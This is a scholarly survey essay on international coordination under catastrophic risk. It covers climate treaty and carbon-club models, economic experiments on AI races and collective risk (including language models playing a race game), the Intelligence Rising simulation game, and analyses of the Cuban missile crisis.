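RICE and DICE are integrated assessment models, which combine an economy with a simple climate. Many other models of this type calculate the cheapest way to meet a given climate target. If cutting a ton of CO2 costs $10 in one country and $80 in another, shifting one ton of cuts from the second country to the first saves $70. The cheapest plan therefore has the same carbon price everywhere. The same reasoning applies over time. *Alternative carbon price trajectories can avoid excessive carbon removal* describes the best price path under a fixed limit on total emissions as one that rises at the discount rate until net emissions reach zero.

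A cost-minimising planner would therefore choose a common carbon price from an early date, and this became the usual starting point for scenarios. In its Fifth Assessment of 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, described such scenarios as a benchmark for estimating costs. In them, all countries start cutting emissions immediately, face a single carbon price and have all the key technologies.

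The same assessment reported that, for a target of about 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases, delaying further action until 2030 raised the median cost of mitigation between 2030 and 2050. The increase was 28% if emissions in 2030 were no more than 55 billion tonnes, and 44% if they were higher. These figures probably understate the cost of delay, because many models could not reach the target after a long delay and so contributed no cost estimate.

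Partial participation is also expensive. In Nordhaus's 2015 model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the percentage cut. If countries with half the world's emissions make the whole world's cut, each must cut twice as deeply at four times the cost, so the total cost doubles. If countries with 29% of emissions make all the cuts, the total is about 3.4 times what a single planner would pay, and they cannot cut world emissions by more than 29% at any price.

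In the mitigation volume of its Sixth Assessment (2022), the IPCC also warns that most global scenarios make no explicit assumptions about fairness between countries or about how income is distributed within regions, and says it is neutral on the assumptions behind them. A government that takes its national target from such a scenario is therefore treating a benchmark as advice, even though the scenario doesn't settle who should pay.

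### Why treaties stay small or shallow

A treaty is the obvious way for separate nations to get closer to the planner's outcome. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concludes that a treaty can do little when no outside authority can enforce it and many countries share the resource.

A simple case that Nordhaus also uses shows why. Ten identical countries can cut emissions. Each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting $q$ units costs a country $q^2/2$. A country on its own cuts one unit. A group of $m$ countries that maximises its members' joint welfare cuts $m$ units each, because every unit now benefits $m$ members. If one member leaves, the others reduce their cuts to $m-1$ each and the leaver goes back to one unit. Leaving aside outsiders, who cut one unit either way, a member stays only if

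$$\frac{m^2}{2}\ \ge\ (m-1)^2+\frac12,$$

which holds for groups of up to three. In a treaty of all ten, each country gets 50 by staying and 81.5 by leaving, although with no treaty at all each would get only 9.5.

A country thinking of leaving would have little reason to believe a threat by the other members to scrap the treaty, because once it had left, the other nine would each get 41.5 by carrying on and 9.5 by scrapping it. One of Barrett's two models leads to the same conclusion when countries deal with each other repeatedly and can use only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out.

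In the simple case, the limit of three holds however many countries there are, so a treaty achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as the number of countries grows. With four countries, a treaty of three achieves two thirds of the gain from full cooperation. With ten it achieves 12%, and with 200 about 0.03%. Meanwhile, the gain available to each country from full cooperation rises from 4.5 to 40.5 to nearly 20,000.

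A treaty can keep more members by requiring smaller cuts. Suppose all ten countries cut two units each instead of ten, and the other nine reduce their cuts to 1.8 units each if one leaves. A country's payoff is then 18 if it stays and 16.7 if it leaves. Every country stays, but the treaty achieves only about a fifth of the possible gain.

### Climate clubs

To address this problem, Nordhaus proposes a climate club that penalizes countries for staying out. Members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike scrapping a treaty, a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, because it improves their terms of trade, so members would be willing to carry out the threat.

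Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would gain by joining a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton of CO2 if the other rich countries had already joined. With no tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside, but with a 4% tariff it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside.

The full simulation has 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. With no tariff, no region joins at any of the four prices. When Nordhaus starts the simulation without penalties and with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, their coalition falls apart every time.

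| Club's carbon price | Emission cut if all regions join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% for all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% for all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% for over 90% of the gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

With a carbon price of $100 and a medium tariff, so many regions stay out of the club that the global average carbon price is lower than with a $50 club. To join, a large country has to raise its price from the $2.50 it would choose on its own to $25 in one case, and from $10 to $100 in the other, while the tariff hurts it equally in both. So the club has a version of Barrett's problem, and it works least well when carbon does the most harm.

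The simulation also assumes that countries have already changed trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. This is a lot to assume, because the countries that expect to pay the tariffs would have to agree. A small club would have little trade to withhold and might well face tariffs in return. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that a treaty must enforce participation but doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases. (The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did use trade restrictions.)

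### The planner's price and the actual price

According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 carbon pricing policies now cover just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 per tonne of CO2. If the other 71% of emissions are priced at zero, the world average is about $6. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, get the same figure for current world policy using a different method.

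Whether $6 is close to what a planner would choose depends on the estimate used. The 1996 taxes are per ton of carbon, which produces 3.67 tons of CO2, so the cooperative tax of $6.19 is $1.69 per ton of CO2. Nordhaus's central estimate of the social cost of carbon in *Climate Clubs* is about $25. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, published in 2022, puts it at $185, with a range from $44 to $413. The table roughly converts today's $6 into the dollars used in each estimate and, for the last two estimates, applies the 12% rule to find what separate nations would choose.

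| Estimate | Planner's price | Separate nations' price | Today's price in the same dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Yang, for 2000 | $1.69 | $0.07 | about $2.50 |
| Nordhaus | $25 | $3 | about $4 |
| *Comprehensive evidence* | $185 | $22 | about $5 |

Governments, acting separately, now price carbon above the level that a single planner would have chosen for 2000 under the 1996 estimate. They do slightly more than narrow self-interest would recommend under the 2015 estimate, but much less under the 2022 estimate. If the 2022 estimate is right, part of the shortfall must come from something other than free-riding, such as short-sightedness or domestic politics.

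The planner's carbon price has risen more than fiftyfold after inflation. Part of the rise is because later emissions do somewhat more harm, but most of it comes from changes in methods and assumptions. In RICE, lowering one discount rate from 3% to 1% quadruples the carbon tax. Uncertainty about what the planner should want can therefore matter more than the number of decision-makers, which changes the price by a factor of eight under the 12% rule and 25 in the original RICE results.

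Carbon prices are only a rough measure of effort. They leave out regulations and subsidies for clean energy, which would raise the figure, and subsidies for fossil fuels, which would lower it.

Countries' policies only partly fit the non-cooperative prediction. Nordhaus and Yang expected the United States and Europe to make the largest efforts and most other countries to ignore the problem for the time being. But the United States has no national carbon price, while India and Viet Nam now have pricing policies. Governments have motives that RICE omits. Carbon pricing raised more than $107 billion in 2025, and the European Union's charge on carbon-heavy imports gives its trading partners a reason to tax carbon themselves.

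### Better equilibria without a planner

The non-cooperative solution in RICE assumes that each country takes the others' policies as fixed. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, instead model five equal powers, each following a rule that sets its emissions according to how much carbon is already in the atmosphere.

Earlier work concentrated on an equilibrium in which every power emits less as carbon builds up. This gives each power an incentive to emit more, because the others will respond by emitting less. The five powers still achieve a little more than half of the possible gain over ignoring climate damage.

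Jaakkola and Wagener find all the equilibria in which the five powers follow the same rule, and the best ones achieve between 80% and 100% of the possible gain. In one of these, the powers emit heavily for 13 years, until the stock of carbon reaches a set limit. They then all abruptly cut their emissions to about 6% of what they would emit if they ignored the damage. If the stock rose above the limit, all five would emit more and let it drift up to a far higher level. Each power stays within the limit to avoid this. Once the drift began, emitting more would be each power's best response to the others.

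There are also very bad equilibria at high carbon levels, where every power emits heavily because none could stop the rise alone. Jaakkola and Wagener conclude that climate negotiations are more about choosing a good equilibrium than dividing a small surplus, and that a radical target may be easier to sustain than a gradual one.

This is much more hopeful than Barrett's result, largely because the two analyses differ in which threats they treat as believable. Once the stock had passed the limit, all five powers would prefer to agree on a fresh start instead of letting the climate deteriorate. If they expect to do that, the threat of letting it deteriorate no longer deters anyone. Barrett rules out threats of this kind. Jaakkola and Wagener allow them, and acknowledge that each of their equilibria is open to renegotiation from some starting points. They also assume that the powers are identical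 and can cut emissions immediately. Bach, Tafreshi and Akçay (2026) examine what happens when countries are unequal, and reach the conclusion in their title, *Inequality can prevent cooperation in a minimal differential game for climate mitigation*.

### From climate change to existential risk

Climate damage in these models is gradual, so partial cooperation brings partial benefits. Nordhaus and Yang thought a failure to cooperate was unlikely to cause economic disaster within a century, though it would lose seven eighths of the potential gain. Barrage and Nordhaus put the damage from 3°C of warming at 3.1% of world output, but they warn that their formula ignores thresholds and is unsuited to warming above 4°C. On this view, a treaty that covers 29% of emissions does some good. But if any one of a hundred laboratories could cause human extinction, a treaty covering 29 of them would leave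 71 still able to do it.

An enormous loss can also make cooperation less necessary. A country acting alone sets its carbon price at its share of the global harm. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that ending net emissions would take a price of about $515 per tonne in 2050. If a country's share of the harm matches its share of world output, a country with a tenth of output would end its net emissions without a treaty once the global harm exceeded $5,150 per tonne. For a country with a thousandth of output, the harm would have to exceed $515,000 per tonne. So if only a few great powers can cause a catastrophe, and they believe in the danger, self-interest may be enough to stop them. It is much less likely to be enough if hundreds of small actors can each cause one and each would have to pay a lot to prevent it.

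Nordhaus briefly considers a sharp threshold, a level of emissions beyond which damage is unlimited. If the countries' combined cuts are only just enough to stay below it, no country would want to withdraw on its own, because that would cause the catastrophe. The problem then becomes a stag hunt, although the countries may still disagree over who should make the cuts. This assumes the countries know where the threshold is, and Barrett and Dannenberg ran experiments to test what people do when its location is uncertain.

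Climate models also leave out competition to finish first. A country gains from burning cheap fuel, but it gains nothing extra by emitting more than its neighbours. In the AI race models, that competition is part of the danger, so the gap between the planner's results and those of separate nations in RICE is a poor guide to the gap in a race.

Finally, emissions are hard to hide. Inspectors can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and anyone can measure the carbon in the atmosphere. The rules in Jaakkola and Wagener's model depend on that atmospheric measurement, and members of Nordhaus's club need to know which countries keep to the agreed carbon price. Dangerous research has no comparable public measure. Outsiders can see a large data centre but may not know what its owners are training there, and a small biology laboratory can conceal even more.

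## Experiments and simulation exercises

The race and treaty models show what actors would do if they calculated correctly. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by paying them to play simplified versions of the same games. They can also measure the coordination gap directly, because they set the payoffs and so know what a planner for the group would choose.

### A race for two pounds

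In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

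A winner who had always been unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the treatment. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none.

The first three columns of payoffs below follow from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows how often people chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

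| Maximum risk | Each player's payoff if both are always safe | If both are always unsafe | Payoff from one unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the two higher levels of maximum risk, a planner acting for both players would have them stay safe throughout, so the 56% at a maximum risk of 90% is a clear sign of coordination failure. At 10%, the pair does slightly better if both are unsafe, so the 64% in that treatment does not indicate a coordination failure.

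Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The payoffs may explain the first result. One unsafe move in nine is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who is always safe, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so it is worth almost as much at 90% as at 60%.

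The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing these results. Players acted unsafely more often in it, but the comparison is weak because the treatments ran on different dates and drew different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% treatment and 23% in the 60% treatment.

The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. This fits the objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In a second analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the odds were about 1.3 to 1.8 times as high, depending on the player's own last move.

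The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. Players who were behind were more likely to act unsafely if both players had been safe in the previous round. If the player had just acted unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole race up to that point.

Two features limit what the experiment can show about existential risk. Players could lose at most a few pounds. More importantly, a player's unsafe moves could never destroy the opponent's earnings, so the race lacked the kind of externality that drives the formal race models. People might be more careful if they could ruin a stranger as well as themselves, or less careful because a cautious player could be ruined anyway. The design can't distinguish between these possibilities.

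### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

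GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but Pham and colleagues show that an average can hide large differences in how the race unfolds. They sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The best predictor of the next choice was the opponent's last move for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. An analyst who substituted a language model for human players would therefore probably see too little variety, and might see the wrong reactions.

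Claude Opus 5 almost always acted unsafely when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. Given the payoffs above, this is close to what a single planner would choose for both players. When the same model plays both sides with the same instructions, one policy is in effect making both players' choices, so the coordination gap can disappear without any agreement.

Competing laboratories would not give their systems the same instructions, though, and instructions strongly affected the models' choices. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six versions to the most risk-seeking, Claude Opus 5's rate of unsafe choices rose by 82 percentage points. Across the models they tested this way, the increase ranged from about 50 to 98 points. A model may cooperate with its copy only because neither was told to win.

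It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The larger models may do much better, but several of the seven models are small, cheap versions, so their choices are poor evidence about the strongest systems.

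People also departed from the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common. At its main settings, Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model gives 98% unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People played unsafe equally often in both treatments. The model fits their behaviour only if payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread, which removes most of what the theory was meant to explain.

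### When nobody knows where the edge is

Climate experiments come closer to existential risk in one respect, because everyone in the group suffers the catastrophe. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* summarises and repeats. Six people receive €40 each and have ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund, with each person paying €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they reach the target together, they keep whatever they haven't paid in. If they miss it, they lose that money too, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

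Paying a fair share costs each player €20 and leaves €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. A planner who cared only about the players' money would therefore pay at 90%, be indifferent at 50% and refuse at 10%. Some players may also have valued the newspaper advertisement about climate change that the fund paid for. Most groups missed the target, but only the 90% treatment clearly shows a coordination gap. In that treatment, everyone paying a fair share is an equilibrium that leaves each player an expected €16 better off than if nobody paid, yet only about half the groups succeeded.

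Talking may help with this problem. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results in a similar game when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication made no difference to committed free riders, but it helped the more generous players keep paying when the group had fallen behind.

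Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players negotiate and varied what they knew. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

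When the students knew the threshold, contributing 15 chips each was an equilibrium, because a student who contributed nothing would save €6 but bring on a loss of €15. In a second treatment, the threshold was still 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In two further treatments, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed.

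| Treatment | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold changes each student's incentives. Within the uncertain range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every member. Together with the usual €0.05 return, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 but costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so a planner would buy all 200 and remove the danger. Each member would then finish with €30, only €2.50 less than when the threshold is known. But when students choose separately, the uncertainty eliminates the equilibrium in which they avoid catastrophe.

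Uncertainty about the threshold also affected whether students kept their promises. With a known threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one student broke a pledge. With an unknown threshold, students proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but between 75% and 82% then gave less than they had promised. They were still more generous than theory predicts, since purely self-interested players would have contributed nothing. However, they gave only half of what was needed, which left them no safer than if they had given nothing.

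Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should rely less on fear of a threshold and more on other measures, such as trade restrictions. Whether their result carries over to existential risk depends on the size of the loss. In their game, if a catastrophe cost each student more than €95 instead of €15, even a selfish student would find the last expensive chip worth buying, as long as the others had done their part, and full cooperation would again be an equilibrium. Narrowing the uncertain range from 100 chips to fewer than 16 would have the same effect. A government that believed it faced extinction might therefore behave more like the students who knew the threshold. However, governments disagree about whether the danger from advanced AI is real, while the students had no reason to doubt the catastrophe in their game.

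### Players who come later

Players in these games bear the losses from their own choices. With existential risk, much of the loss falls on people who don't yet exist, and cooperation seems to weaken when the benefits come later or go to others. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes an experiment on this by Milinski and colleagues. Groups cooperated most when success earned them money at once. They cooperated less when the money came several weeks later, and less still when the benefit went to future generations.

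In *Cooperating with the Future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied how a voting rule could protect later players. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If together they take no more than 50, the pool refills for the next five people. Otherwise, later groups get nothing. When people decided individually, a minority of heavy users almost always exhausted the pool quickly. Even one heavy user can be enough. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool does not refill.

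Under the voting rule, all five propose an amount and everyone receives the median, so the person who wants 20 gets 10 like everybody else and the pool survives. Groups that voted preserved the pool consistently. The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

Voting protected the pool only when it bound every player, and failed when some remained free to take what they liked. With a partly binding vote, the group still makes a single decision, but that decision is not global because it doesn't bind everyone.

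The result suggests that most people would choose restraint under a treaty on dangerous technology, but that a treaty that leaves some countries out may fail. It doesn't show how to get countries to accept a binding vote, because the experimenters imposed the rule and enforced it at no cost to the players, and heavy users had no way to refuse. Players who showed restraint also gave up only 10 units, worth a small amount of money. A country that has to give up a large military or commercial advantage has a much stronger reason to reject the vote.

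### Whether groups correct their members' mistakes

Most of these players decide alone, whereas governments and companies make many decisions in committees. A committee might notice errors that one person would miss, which would make it more like the rational actor in the models. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using three large experiments on foreign policy choices.

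"Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making" compares groups with individuals on three biases that tend to make people more hawkish: valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it, assuming that harm was deliberate, and gambling more readily to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. More diverse groups did no better and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

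This makes it easier to apply the results of experiments on individuals to groups, at least for these three biases. It also weakens the case for treating a state as a rational actor merely because many people take part in its decisions. The first bias could hinder arms control, since a government might reject a fair limit on AI because its rival suggested it. But groups assembled for an experiment lack the departments, careers and competing sources of information that Graham Allison described in the Cuban missile crisis, any of which could reduce or worsen the errors.

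### Playing governments and laboratories

Simulation exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they offer richer choices and involve more knowledgeable players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held between 2020 and 2024. The teams represent the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies from both countries. A typical session has 8 to 12 players.

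Each turn covers two years. The teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' and may keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team finishes an AI system powerful enough to transform society, a final roll determines whether the system is safe.

The companies almost always ended up racing when their research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. There were few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and at least one party usually broke them. In quite a few sessions, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system.

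In almost every session, the facilitators offered teams with a finished AI system the option of delaying deployment for safety, but no team took it for that reason. Some sessions included a pause before anyone had built such a system, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. This casts some doubt on Bostrom's suggestion of developing AI quickly and pausing just before launch, since the players paused only at the earlier stage. But the game ends soon after deployment, and players have victory conditions to meet. A team that waits on the last turn gains nothing from the safer world that would follow, so the format encourages teams to deploy at the end despite the risk.

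Players probably did not race because they were unaware of the danger. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. People who worry about AI still raced when they played a company. This suggests that roles and incentives can outweigh personal views, although players may also have felt that they were supposed to portray a reckless company.

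The sessions are also relevant to whether states can be treated as unitary actors. The players for China and its technology company spent most of their turns at the same table, planning moves together without being told to. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. When an American election moved the presidency from the Democrats to the Republicans, other teams often could no longer rely on earlier agreements.

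The rules partly explain why China appears more unified than the United States. The facilitators make it harder for the American team to nationalise a company than for the Chinese team, and they hold an American election every second turn, decided partly by dice. Most players came from Europe and North America, so China's apparent unity may also partly reflect how Westerners imagine China. The game's design affects other results too. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes the finding that governments reacted too slowly less informative. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to defect.

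The evidence also comes from just three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so phrases such as "quite a few games" give no reliable estimate of how often anything would happen in reality.

The exercise is more useful for finding moves that the formal models leave out. Theft was one of the most common, with teams stealing research secrets or trained AI models. If a rival can steal a finished system, a lead is worth less, and a laboratory that slows down to improve its security may give up less than a race model implies. An attack by the losing side can make winning dangerous even if the AI is safe. Both possibilities are worth adding to a model, even without precise probabilities.

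RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run a related series of exercises called *The Day After AGI*, in which players act as senior US national security officials during a crisis involving advanced AI. Having several players represent one government can show where its officials would disagree, which a game with one player per country can't. This format is less suited to measuring a coordination gap, because if the organisers script the other government's moves, the players can't discover whether an offer of restraint would have worked.

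## Case histories: how governments have decided under extreme risk

Simulation exercises can't settle how governments behave when the danger is real, because the players' lives aren't at risk. The Cuban missile crisis is among the best-documented real cases. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October 1962. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

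The assumption that a government acts as one rational decision-maker should hold in this case if it holds anywhere, because a small group met in secret, faced a single overriding threat and answered to a president who could give orders. Whatever the assumption leaves out here, it probably also leaves out in slower decisions that involve more people.

### Three accounts of one crisis

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains the American blockade in three ways. In the rational-actor account, the nation chooses as a single person would. In the organisational account, a government is a loose collection of large bodies, such as the Navy and the CIA, which mostly follow their established routines. In the bargaining account, policy results from officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of power pushing for different things.

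The rational-actor account works best for what happened at sea on 24 October. As the blockade took effect, eighteen Soviet cargo ships heading for Cuba stopped in the water. The United States had overwhelming naval superiority in the Caribbean, and the blockade let Khrushchev avoid a clash simply by keeping the ships away. An analyst could have predicted this from the balance of forces, without knowing anything about Soviet ministries. (The US Navy suspected that the ships were only waiting for submarine escorts.)

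The late discovery of the Soviet missiles in Cuba makes more sense as a product of organizational routine than as the choice of a single decision-maker. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September. His report took nine days to reach CIA headquarters, which was normal, and arrived two days after the heads of American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send such weapons. By 4 October officials had enough evidence to order a flight over western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later. The State Department wanted a less risky method, such as drones. The CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly, and after the Air Force won, its pilots had to learn to fly the CIA's modified planes. A single decision-maker who suspected that there were nuclear missiles in Cuba would probably not have delayed the flight for ten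 days over who should fly it.

The choice of a blockade over an air strike fits the bargaining account. Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. But by the second evening, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and the president's brother Robert, three of his most trusted advisers, had united behind a blockade. The supporters of a strike included the military chiefs and the director of the CIA, and Allison thinks who they were influenced Kennedy more than their arguments did.

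An Air Force error also helped the blockade's supporters. The Air Force said it could not guarantee destroying more than 90% of the missiles, and its plan called for as many as 500 sorties. It had classed the missiles as "mobile" and never studied a smaller strike in detail. Civilian experts studied one the following week and found that moving the missiles would take six days. A surgical strike then became an option, but the blockade was already in place.

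Allison wrote before most of the records were public, and later evidence has affected the three accounts differently. According to the National Security Archive, notes and transcripts released in the 1980s show a president determined to avoid an invasion once the military chiefs admitted that air strikes might miss some missiles. That looks more like one person's decision than a compromise between factions.

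The organisational account has gained support, at least as a description of the danger. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* describes several possible flashpoints that the highest officials mostly knew nothing about. Kennedy's control over decisions such as the blockade did not extend to risks he had never heard of. On 27 October, for example, a U-2 strayed over Siberia and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Each fighter carried nuclear-tipped missiles, because deploying nuclear weapons was standard procedure.

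Some of Allison's evidence for the organisational account is weaker. He argues that the Navy never carried out Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, but he infers this from the positions of a few ships and admits the reconstruction is somewhat speculative.

On the Soviet side, power was more concentrated but the planning was no better. According to *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok 2023), a Soviet missile commander flew over Cuba in July 1962 and noticed that there weren't enough palm trees to hide the missiles. The American Scholar's review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* quotes another general's warning that Cuba had nowhere "to hide a chicken, let alone a rocket". The plan depended on secrecy, but Khrushchev went ahead. When he learned that U-2 flights had revealed the missiles, he ordered the ships to speed up. Washington was also badly informed. The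 CIA believed there were about 4,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, roughly a tenth of the true number.

### Was the rational actor given a fair trial?

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that Allison made the rational actor too simple to succeed. The actor seems to pursue one main goal, considers only a single moment, and has no doubts about the other side's motives. Most seriously, the formal model leaves out how the other side will respond.

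Their example is a game in which the United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba, while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. Close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if the missiles are there and −1 if they are not. Casual inspection is worth −1 if they are there and 2 if they are not. If the Soviet Union installs missiles with probability $p$, the two policies are equally good for the United States when

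$$p-(1-p)=-p+2(1-p),\quad\text{that is,}\quad p=0.6.$$

The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if inspection is casual. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, and in the only equilibrium the Soviet Union installs them 60% of the time. In this game, American intelligence could be wrong about Cuba even if both governments were perfectly rational. The mistaken September estimate is therefore not by itself evidence against the rational-actor account.

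Bendor and Hammond also doubt that simple routines must produce simple behaviour in an organisation. Chess has only a few rules but practically unlimited possibilities. Organisations can also be more reliable than their parts. If three teams work separately on a component and each has an even chance of finishing on time, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. The same arithmetic produces the unilateralist's curse, so whether many independent attempts are a safeguard or a danger depends on whether everybody wants one to succeed. These are theoretical possibilities, and Bendor and Hammond don't claim that the agencies worked this way in 1962. The ten-day delay is still hard to explain without the agencies' habits and rivalries.

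Bendor and Hammond's objection to the bargaining account is stronger. They question why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. Officials who argue fiercely may share goals and disagree only about what will work. Kennedy's advisers all wanted to avoid both a nuclear war and a Soviet triumph, and there is little sign that Kennedy accepted the blockade as a concession to anyone. Bendor and Hammond also object that the account includes so many factors, down to the officials' personalities, that almost any outcome would fit it.

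The bargaining and organisational accounts are also hard to tell apart. Allison uses both to explain the ten-day delay. The organisational account attributes it to agencies fighting over territory, and the bargaining account to officials' reluctance to risk losing a plane over Cuba while the president was publicly denying that there were offensive missiles there. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the theory in a 1999 edition of Allison's book *Essence of Decision*. Bernstein (2000) argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original conceptual problems.

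In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government was close to a single decision-maker when it chose the blockade, but much further from one when it gathered information and deployed its forces. For a strategist advising a government about an existential risk, problems with information and execution could matter more than the choice itself, because a president who accepts excellent advice may still depend on an agency that has never practised carrying it out.

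### Two tables at once

Presidents can dismiss their advisers but not their voters or legislators. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreigners and with people at home at the same time and needs a deal that satisfies both. He calls the set of international agreements that a country's domestic groups would ratify its "win-set".

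Suppose two leaders are negotiating how long to suspend a dangerous line of research, and both would like five years. The first country's legislature will accept at most six years, and the second country's will accept no fewer than four, because a shorter suspension would not justify the disruption. They can therefore agree on anything from four to six years. If the first legislature lowers its limit to three years, no deal is possible, although neither leader has changed their mind. If it lowers its limit to four, the first leader is in a strong position to insist on four years. Domestic constraints can improve a country's bargaining position, but constraints that are too tight make agreement impossible.

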